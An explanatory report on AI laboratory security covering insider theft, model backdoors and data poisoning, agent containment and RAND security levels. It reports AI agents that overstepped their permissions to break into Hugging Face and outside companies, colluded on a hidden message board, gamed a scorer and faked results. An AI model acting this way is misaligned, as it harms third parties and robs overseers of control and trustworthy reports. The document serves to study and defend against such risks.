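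### Linwei Ding at Google

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, has gone further through the courts. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files from Google's network to his personal account on Google's cloud service. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the trial covered more than 2,000 pages. These pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. He downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google.

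At the time, a start-up in China offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company there, which planned to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document from Ding's company about Google's platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said that an intern used Ding's badge while he was in China to make it seem that he was working at Google's office.

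A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the material for the benefit of China. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. No evidence at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with that government.

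Ding's convictions for stealing trade secrets still stand, and he is appealing. On 1 September the judge, who thought the standard range of zero to six months too lenient, sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. If that is a severe sentence for such a theft, a state or a rich company could afford to pay someone well to take the risk.

Ding took know-how rather than model weights, and his files would mostly help someone who could afford thousands of chips. A company may also be slow to notice an insider. Ding's uploads went on for almost a year, and traffic from Google's network to Google's cloud may not have looked unusual.

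### Whether spies are already inside

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo about his concern that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He called it "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after an outsider had broken into OpenAI and taken details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels that the whole company could read.

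The best argument for this view is that entry has been fairly easy. The five people who spoke to Reuters said some employees had warned for years that foreign governments could easily get sensitive information. In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described a narrower loss of some business contacts and basic account records. If a small company can get that far, an intelligence agency with 100 people and a year could presumably get further.

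This supports the claim that states could have people inside, but it is weak evidence that they do. Of the two best-documented cases, Alfozan's has not gone to trial, and in Ding's a judge rejected the link to a government. Prosecutors have also accused three engineers in San Jose of stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies and sending data to places including Iran (US Department of Justice, *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*). These are also allegations, and moving data to Iran doesn't by itself show that the Iranian government asked for it.

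The claim that states have spies in AI laboratories is hard to test, because people who believe it could take either an arrest or the absence of arrests as support. They can argue that good spies don't get caught, which may be true. The claim remains an opinion until a court convicts someone of spying on a laboratory for a state, or an intelligence agency publishes specific evidence. A laboratory doesn't need to settle the question before it protects itself, since an employee who sells secrets to a start-up can do much of the same damage.

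### What vetting can catch

Vetting means checking whether someone is likely to be trustworthy before giving them access, and sometimes again later. Companies commonly check references and criminal records. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include government-standard vetting only at the levels designed to stop states, and say some measures at those levels may require government help.

Checks at hiring work best against planted candidates, whose pasts may contain false jobs or suspicious contacts, and are much less effective against people who change after they join. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before the uploads began, and his contacts with the Chinese start-up came even later. Repeated checks would have had a better chance of catching him, as would a rule requiring staff to report outside jobs, although he concealed his from Google.

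Even a good check for spies will mostly flag innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 staff, 5 of whom are spies, and its check flags 80% of spies and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag 4 spies and about 100 honest people, so about 96% of those flagged would be innocent. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any realistic number of spies. If the laboratory refused to employ anyone the check flagged, it would lose about 25 honest people for each spy.

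That burden would fall mainly on foreign-born staff if the check relied on nationality or family abroad. Academic science offers a warning in the China Initiative, a US government programme that prosecuted researchers over undisclosed links to China. The American Institute of Physics reported that the Justice Department argued such concealment was part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research, while critics said it was prosecuting people who had meant no harm and had at worst broken minor administrative rules. The jury in the trial of one scientist, Anming Hu, could not agree on a verdict, and the judge acquitted him in 2021.

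Nationality is also a poor guide to who will steal. One of the two Twitter employees accused of working for Saudi Arabia was an American citizen, and money can tempt anybody. Supporters of stricter vetting are right that a government can more easily threaten someone whose parents live in its territory. But that employee is a possible victim, and a laboratory that treats such people as suspects gives them a reason not to report threats. It would do better to offer help to anyone who reports one.

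Stricter vetting can also make hiring harder, because months of background checks would send some candidates to a competitor. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because they think open discussion leads to better ideas. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", though he was describing how they see the competition and not defending that view.

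Limiting what each person can access seems a better first step than vetting. Access limits apply to staff of every nationality and still work when vetting fails. Deep background checks make the most sense for the few people who could copy the weights or switch off the alarms. If that group has 50 members, the same hypothetical check would wrongly flag about one of them, and the laboratory could investigate that case carefully before making a decision.

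### How AI helps weaker attackers

RAND's attacker classes depend on people, time and money, and an attacker with a good AI model may need less of each. For example, the security company Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used a model from Anthropic to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and then reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the main code repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers for sharing their findings and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

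This was a small operation by headcount, somewhere between OC2 and OC3. The researchers were professionals, so their success doesn't show what an amateur could do with the same model. It also doesn't show how far they would have got without AI. OpenAI says the repository they reached did not contain the weights.

AI can also make stolen information easier to use. OpenAI's main repository was dense and complicated, which may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material. A spy with 540 audio files once needed people to listen to them, but software can now transcribe them all and find the few useful minutes.

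According to the complaint against Alfozan, a chatbot gave advice on building a hidden recorder. The advice probably mattered less because a trained engineer could have found the instructions elsewhere. The defenders also had AI, which OpenAI said had helped to identify him.

AI helps attackers most with the first four categories on RAND's list, which cover software flaws, passwords and access controls and contain 15 of the 38 methods. It helps less with getting a person into a conference room, bribing an engineer or intercepting a country's telephone traffic. States therefore keep an advantage that criminals can't get from AI, and states can use AI too.

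RAND scored the attack methods in 2024 and warned that the feasibility of some might change substantially. Some of the eight methods that only states could use then may already be within reach of a skilled criminal group. A laboratory that decided in 2024 which attackers it could ignore should check again, starting with the attacks that need only a computer.

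## Sabotaged models and AI systems that act without permission

An attacker who gets into a laboratory can alter a model instead of copying it. No files leave the laboratory, so alarms that detect large transfers don't go off. A laboratory's own AI agents can also break into other companies' computers without any attacker telling them to, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026. Security that concentrates on theft can miss both sabotage and break-ins by the laboratory's own agents.

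### How one altered model reaches many users

Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to sort referral letters by urgency. Somebody at the laboratory has given the model a backdoor, so that it marks any letter containing a certain phrase as routine. The hospital tests the model on a few hundred old letters, none of which contains the phrase, and finds nothing wrong. Every other customer uses the same weights, so the backdoor reaches all of them on the day of release. If the laboratory discovers the backdoor, it can replace the hosted model for everyone at once, but if its weights had been published, the laboratory couldn't recall the copies.

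Someone with no access to a laboratory's systems can try to sabotage a model by publishing text online that the laboratory may collect as training data. An insider, or someone who has stolen an insider's password, can change the training code, the post-training examples or the finished weights.

A backdoor in one model can also spread to later models, because laboratories now use one model to help build the next. The older model writes practice examples, grades the newer model's answers and writes some of the training code. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a malicious employee or a misbehaving model could corrupt later models through any of these tasks, and that the damage could build up over time and be hard to detect. For example, a grader with a backdoor might give high marks to programs with a certain security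 flaw, and the new model would learn to write programs with that flaw.

Reading the training examples may not reveal sabotage. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect generally disappeared when the two models started from different weights. That limits the danger of a trait spreading between different companies' models, but a laboratory often trains several versions of a model from the same starting weights.

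### Poisoned data and a dismissed intern

A small number of malicious documents may be enough to sabotage a frontier model, even though it learns from a vast amount of text. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study in which they trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added documents to the training data that contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, but 100 documents did not work reliably. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

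If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, collecting more data doesn't protect a model, and one person could easily write enough of them. But the experiment taught models to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and easy to notice. It does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something subtle, such as adding a flaw to a program, or that the behaviour would survive post-training. An outsider also can't be sure that a laboratory will collect and keep the planted pages.

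An insider can interfere with a model's training directly. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It rejected online claims that the sabotage had involved 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial projects were unaffected. It later reportedly sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. These are the company's allegations, and they describe disruption rather than a backdoor. Disruption is easier to notice because the training visibly goes wrong, whereas someone planting a backdoor would want the training to go well.

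### Looking for a backdoor

In 2020 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors in finished models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes two main methods.

Weight analysis means searching a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the examiner has a set of similar ones for comparison. In a large, complex model, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Frontier models are about the worst case, because they are enormous and few comparable models exist.

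Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's bad behaviour to an input that would cause it. It was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew, but it takes a lot of computing power. Guessing would take far too long. If a model distinguishes 100,000 pieces of words, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-piece triggers, and trying a million a second would take about 32 years. A trigger can also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation rather than a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues conclude that such attacks make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models.

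Models also learn false shortcuts that nobody planted. An image model that has mostly seen cows in fields may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit such a mistake in the same way as a planted trigger. An examiner who finds a strange reaction therefore can't tell from the reaction alone whether somebody put it there.

Removing a backdoor is also an unsolved problem. The methods TrojAI tried reduced the danger, but nobody could be certain that the model was clean afterwards. A laboratory that finds a backdoor may have to retrain from an earlier version of the model.

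These results are probably a little too pessimistic for a laboratory. TrojAI was designed to help organisations that receive a finished model and cannot see how it was trained. A laboratory has the training data, the code and earlier versions of the model, so it can record who changed what and compare a suspect model with one from before the change. The hospital is worse off than the organisations TrojAI was designed to help, because a customer of a hosted model cannot examine its weights.

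### An agent as an insider

Like its software engineers, a laboratory's AI agents increasingly have passwords, access to code and some knowledge of how computer systems fail. Delaney and colleagues point out that models used inside a company often have access to its training systems, weights and security controls. They assess these models much as they assess human insiders, by means, motive and opportunity. An agent's means are its skills, and its opportunities depend on its permissions and on how closely anyone monitors it.

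Motive is harder to define for an AI agent than for a person, because an agent can cause harm without having a grudge or debts. During training, software scores a model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a model gets a high score by finding the answers online instead of solving the problem, training strengthens that habit. Researchers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking. A skilled enough model with this habit may break into a computer just because the answers might be there.

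An AI agent differs from an employee in several ways. It works much faster and doesn't need to sleep. A laboratory can also run thousands of copies of it, and they would all share the same bad habits. Fear of dismissal or prison deters most people from breaking into another company, but a court can't punish an agent.

A laboratory also has powers over an agent that no employer has over its staff. It can record every command, read the reasoning the model writes out as it works, test the same model in thousands of invented situations and switch off every copy. These measures are not foolproof, because the written reasoning may be incomplete and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

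### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each task, the model must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other.

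Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of them had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents that got stuck began looking for other ways to pass, and some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared service for installing software. About 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

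OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

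Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and took it to mean that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hundreds turned to Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

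OpenAI describes the agents' motive slightly differently, saying they were trying to find solutions online. The reviewers' explanation fits the sequence of events better, because the agents already had the flags and many had concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained some private data, four private code repositories, and passwords and keys for the company's internal systems. By 19 July other agents had gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI said its customers' data were unaffected.

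More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. Some agents called the attack unethical in their reasoning and refused to take part. One noted that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face's systems and stopped, then continued when another agent posted "GO". An employee's colleagues might report a plan like this, but these agents were mostly copies of one model with the same training, and many treated a message from another copy as permission.

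### Warnings that nobody acted on

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI connected the attack with its agents only on 20 July, after an alarm about the activity in its own systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs. Agents had left their first notes for each other during training in May, and late that month an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and found a message board there too, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. When the agents' heavy traffic brought down the shared service in early July, OpenAI repaired it, closed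 the routes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or did not understand what it meant.

OpenAI has since calculated that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. An alarm also only helps if somebody acts on it, which nobody did in June. OpenAI's new rule for the most serious alerts requires staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The agents took nearly 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of machines, so a half-hour limit could have prevented much of the damage.

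The outside review is strong evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of why they did it. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment apart from free use of its models, and received about 1,300 full records of agents' work. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they said they had disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model themselves. The records were far too long to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that the model had misled them. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the account of that is OpenAI's own.

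### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs, the earliest in April. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

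The three models involved responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained several hundred rows of data. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had noted in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

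Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Under the same conditions, a laboratory that made a few hundred test runs would probably never see such an event, while one that made hundreds of thousands should expect several.

### Dangerous aims or badly built tests

Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the Claude models "broke out" of their test environment. Anthropic disputes that description because the models used a connection that somebody had left open and did not deliberately try to escape. It regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, similarly said OpenAI's agent "wasn't trying to break things".

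Much of the evidence suggests that the test conditions led the models to attack systems outside the task. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and a lot of time, and Anthropic told its models that they could not reach the internet when they could. Both companies asked their models to attack something and switched off the usual safeguards. In later experiments, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software from its products could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task.

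But some of the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the targets were real, or outside the task, and carried on anyway. OpenAI's agents also tried to falsify the records of their work. About 7% of the records that the reviewers studied contained faked results, though all the ones the reviewers noticed were small trials, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI found that attempts to get around a task's limits had become more common during training because successful cheating had earned rewards. A badly built test can expose this habit, but the model carries it into its next task too.

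The models were trying to pass a test, and none of this shows that they wanted to hurt anyone or escape human control. That is only partly reassuring, because an agent that will break into a company for a better score is dangerous whatever its aim. Even the hundredfold reduction may not be enough. If it applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, seven would remain, and it took only one agent to find the company's exposed passwords and share them with the others.

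The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. One faulty setup is unlikely to explain so many cases. However, the count mixes serious break-ins with lesser misconduct and doesn't show how often agents behave well. A better test would give the same models possible and impossible tasks, with and without clear limits, and count how often they overstep. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models and examine their training data, which would make this test possible.

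### Keeping the laboratory's own systems in

A laboratory therefore has to keep attackers out and also keep its own AI systems inside their assigned environments, which security specialists call containment. Anthropic concluded that a capable agent is a substantial threat even where it can reach no sensitive information. The usual practice of protecting the places that hold valuable data can therefore leave a gap, for example in a test environment full of made-up companies, which contains little worth stealing.

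Limits on outgoing traffic slow down both thieves and agents, and a password that opens only one system is of limited use to either. Checking for unfamiliar logins might reveal a thief, but it does not help detect an agent that uses the account the laboratory gave it. Approved connections need particular care. OpenAI had blocked direct access to the internet, but its agents got out through a service they were allowed to use. Data also left through an approved service in EchoLeak.

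Strict containment can deprive agents of software they need to do useful work, and some tests are less realistic without internet access. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident and said that the security work had delayed its research. A laboratory could reserve the strictest containment for models that are good at intrusion and for tests that ask models to attack something, since a model that only summarises documents and has no tools can do much less harm.

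Protection also has to start well before release. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did, and that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During such a period, staff may use versions without the normal safeguards, and few outsiders can examine the model. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so pre-launch checks alone would have missed it. Starting after training would also have been too late, because the agents' first message board appeared while OpenAI was still training them.

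Legislators have begun to cover this period. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for a company's plan. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models are asked to protect themselves against theft and sabotage by their own models.

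Laboratories also write their own assessments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Such a conclusion can go out of date quickly as models improve. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked AI security tasks by cost-effectiveness, and studying how AI systems might attack the computers they run on came fifth. The paper's lead author works at Irregular, which sells security testing and was Anthropic's partner in the failed tests.

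For now, a hospital faces much less of this risk. It usually receives a model that the laboratory has already tested, with the safeguards on, and has no reason to run thousands of copies with instructions to attack software. But OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. An organisation that runs such a model on its own machines, gives it wide access and removes its safeguards would then need to contain it too.

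## Security measures from basic practice to defence against states

Most measures that prevent the theft of a model, or contain the model's own agents, also slow down the people who work with it. RAND's study of model weights sorts such measures into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes everything in the levels below it and should stop the class of attacker with the same number, so a laboratory at SL3 can likely stop a large criminal group or a disloyal employee (OC3).

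| Level | What it should stop | Some of what it adds | What staff notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, access logs, software updates within two weeks | Very little |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights only on servers, physical login keys, outside testers | Frequent logins, no personal use of work devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, narrow interfaces, approval by two people, an insider programme | No copies of the weights, and a review before sensitive work |
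| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing | No phones or laptops near the machines |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network, software and hardware only from extremely reliable sources | Supervision for everyone, and repairs that wait if they would weaken security |

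RAND is less confident about SL5, the top level. It defines systems at SL1 to SL4 as ones that "can likely" stop their attackers, but an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers.

### Doing the ordinary things thoroughly

A company at SL1 buys ordinary protection, such as antivirus software, a firewall and space in a large cloud provider's data centre. Its security team may be one person. RAND advises such companies not to write their own security software, because they would probably introduce more flaws than they fixed.

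SL2 mostly means applying the same measures across the whole organisation and on time. Staff devices must install security updates within 7 days and production systems within 21. Many companies take much longer, and Verizon reports a median of 43 days. Staff log in with a physical key, which, unlike a password, cannot be copied by a fake website. Outside testers try to break in, and a qualified person is on call day and night.

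Under SL2, a researcher can still copy the weights to another server, as long as the same rules cover the copy. SL2 does not address threats from insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this stage.

### Where an organisation that uses AI can stop

A careful hospital should take every SL2 measure that doesn't concern model weights. It also needs parts of SL3, because large criminal groups attack hospitals. It could install critical updates within two days on staff devices and within a week on production systems, disable unapproved USB devices, and check the security of any supplier with access to patient records.

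A hospital that only uses AI has no use for central weight storage or limits on who may copy a model. It also couldn't afford SL3 in full. RAND suggests a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger, which would mean 150 people for a hospital with 3,000 employees.

RAND wrote the levels to prevent the theft of model weights, so they are an incomplete guide for a hospital, which also has to keep treating patients when ransomware locks its computers. A hospital may benefit more from practising a return to paper records than from moving from SL2 to SL3. The UK government's voluntary code of practice fits a hospital's needs better because it sets basic requirements for many types of AI system. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* explains how to apply it.

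Some customers need stronger measures. A power company that expects attacks by a state may need to isolate its control systems, as a laboratory isolates its weights at SL4. If a laboratory lets a customer run a secret model on the customer's own machines, those machines need as much protection as the laboratory's own, since a thief can copy the weights from either place.

### Fewer copies and narrower access

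At SL3 a laboratory's needs clearly differ from a hospital's. The laboratory keeps its weights in a few central places, and researchers can't make another copy. If the laboratory needs a copy for a new data centre, several people, including a senior executive, have to approve it. RAND would let no more than 20 people make copies.

Everyone else uses the weights through an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND describes three kinds. The first is a reviewed service, which can accept text and return only text. The second is a secure environment for up to 100 people, which can run any code a researcher writes but limit how much data comes out. The third is an isolated room where up to 50 people may work freely, but no electronic storage can enter or leave.

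The reviewed service needs careful checking, because a function that looks harmless can leak the model. For example, if a function returns one weight per call, someone can call it repeatedly until they have every weight.

As examples of limits for the secure environment, RAND suggests keeping total output below 1% of the size of the weights per year, but also mentions a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher. With a 1-terabyte model and 50 researchers, those quotas would allow 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the size of the weights. RAND advises planning as if the useful part of the weights were no more than a tenth the size of the file. At a tenth, one dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take the useful part, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months. The laboratory therefore needs a limit on the whole environment as well as on each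 person.

The insider programme includes background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. Staff also learn how to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The finding supports making it easy to report concerns, but it doesn't show how many honest employees behave in the same way.

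Changes to sensitive code need approval from at least two people. Some laboratories may also want decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when anyone opens it, though many experts told RAND that these don't work.

The experts disagreed most sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could never be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Narrow interfaces ease this disagreement, because a researcher who can only send questions to a model is much less dangerous than one who can read the weights file.

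### Limits built into hardware

A state may know of flaws in the software that enforces a laboratory's security rules. At SL4, RAND therefore calls for hardware to enforce the most important rules. The laboratory keeps the weights on separate machines, and the cables or other equipment limit the total data leaving those machines each year to, for instance, 5% of the size of the weights. At that rate, copying all the weights would take 20 years, or two years if the thief compressed them tenfold.

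RAND reports a "heated debate" about such limits. Some experts thought they would barely affect legitimate work and others expected severe harm, and both may be right about different kinds of work. For a model of 3.6 terabytes, a limit of 5% a year allows about half a gigabyte a day, which is plenty for a research team that takes out text and charts. But a chatbot with 100 million daily users can send out about 3 terabytes of text a day. Even if each isolated set-up had its own allowance, the company would need about 6,000 set-ups. RAND says the right threshold needs more research, but one anywhere near 5% would suit a model used internally much better than one on sale to the public.

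SL4 also includes confidential computing. A chip normally has to hold a model's weights in readable form while running it, so an intruder who controls the machine may be able to read them. With confidential computing, a protected part of the chip keeps the key, decrypts the weights and runs only approved code. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step. In 2024 the versions for AI chips were not ready for everyday use and did not protect against physical tampering with the chip.

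Other SL4 measures affect how the company makes decisions. Any change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that an intruder with several stolen accounts can't propose and approve it overnight. The laboratory vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity. Other departments can't pressure the security team into accepting weaker measures.

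### One experiment at three levels

A hypothetical researcher wants to know whether a new model behaves differently when it recognises a test. She plans to give it 10,000 prompts and record its internal activity as it answers.

At SL2 she logs in with her key, copies the weights to a research server and starts her usual analysis software. The first run fails because of a bug, which she fixes in a few minutes. She has results the same afternoon.

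At SL3 that software may no longer work, because popular tools for this kind of research need full access to the weights, according to RAND. She gets permission to run her own code in the secure environment. If the recordings take up 2 megabytes per prompt, they total 20 gigabytes, which would take 20 months to export under her quota of 1 gigabyte a month. So she analyses them inside the environment and takes out only a few charts. This is workable, but she can't send the recordings to a colleague who might spot something she missed.

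The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires a lab employee to work in a shielded room without her phone. Unless she has the highest of five clearances, someone who has it must escort her the whole time. Her prompts first go to a separate area, where software checks them for hidden attacks and a person may review anything it flags. The model runs in a "weight enclave", an isolated group of machines where nobody may write code interactively. Her program must pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before it can run there, and again after every correction.

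Twenty attempts at 15 minutes each would take her five hours, but they would take eight weeks if each one needed two working days of testing and signing. These times are invented, and the real delay would depend on how many reviewers the laboratory employs. She could find many of the bugs by practising on a less sensitive model outside the enclave, where the draft allows quicker experiments.

The behaviour a safety researcher is looking for may appear only in a new model, so strict security can delay the research that would reveal whether that model is dangerous. A laboratory could reduce this delay by reviewing safety experiments first.

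The escort rule may be just as hard to apply. A laboratory with hundreds of researchers would have to give most of them the highest clearance or employ many escorts. The draft describes that clearance as being for the custodians of the weights, so giving it to hundreds of people would defeat much of its purpose.

### Why nobody can buy SL5

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It did not think standard products and methods could protect any system connected to the internet from a determined and capable state.

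Current chips lack some of the necessary protections. According to the SL5 draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to help isolate their memory and check their code, and chip makers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Current chips also can't stop an intruder from combining several approved operations to leak data. Designers have to add these protections before a chip goes into production, so a laboratory can't add them to chips it already owns.

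RAND also recommends developing an AI version of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret key without releasing it. The AI version would return a model's answers but have no way to output its weights.

The buildings also take years. The draft borrows from the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and visitors pass through two sets of interlocking doors. The racks holding the weights need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

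Each enclave must also fit inside one building, which could prevent a laboratory from training a model across several sites. The laboratory would have to use encrypted drives for any transfer above the output limit. The authors speculate that some kinds of training might work with one such delivery a day.

Laboratories also depend on software from many outside developers. RAND's SL5 would restrict them to code they write themselves or get from an extremely reliable source. Replacing the rest would be expensive and might make security worse at first, because fewer people have looked for mistakes in new code than in a popular package.

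A laboratory will probably need a government's help too. It can ask job applicants to fill in a private version of the US government's security questionnaire, but it can check the answers only against sources open to private companies. The National Security Agency's most highly certified encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, Nevo, proposes a national effort to close such gaps.

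Government help has its own risk, because the government that vets the staff may also want access to the model. RAND mostly assumes a foreign thief, but warns that security will be much harder for laboratories in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic operations.

### The draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is trying to make SL5 achievable. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group wants American laboratories to be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The draft gives the target as 2028 or 2029. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the group's leaders, put its size at about 40 people. By March 2026, its technical track alone had about 100.

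Version 0.1 adds requirements to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a laboratory that met every requirement would still not be at SL5. It also leaves important questions open, including how much data may leave an enclave and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

They name three larger uncertainties as well. They don't know whether private vetting can be good enough, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers. They also don't know whether software can reliably detect poisoned training data. Without such detection, limits on outgoing data would still leave the laboratory open to sabotage.

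The draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, but says this does not imply endorsement. Their involvement makes it more likely that the rules are workable, but it also gives companies that would pay for the measures a say in how strict they are.

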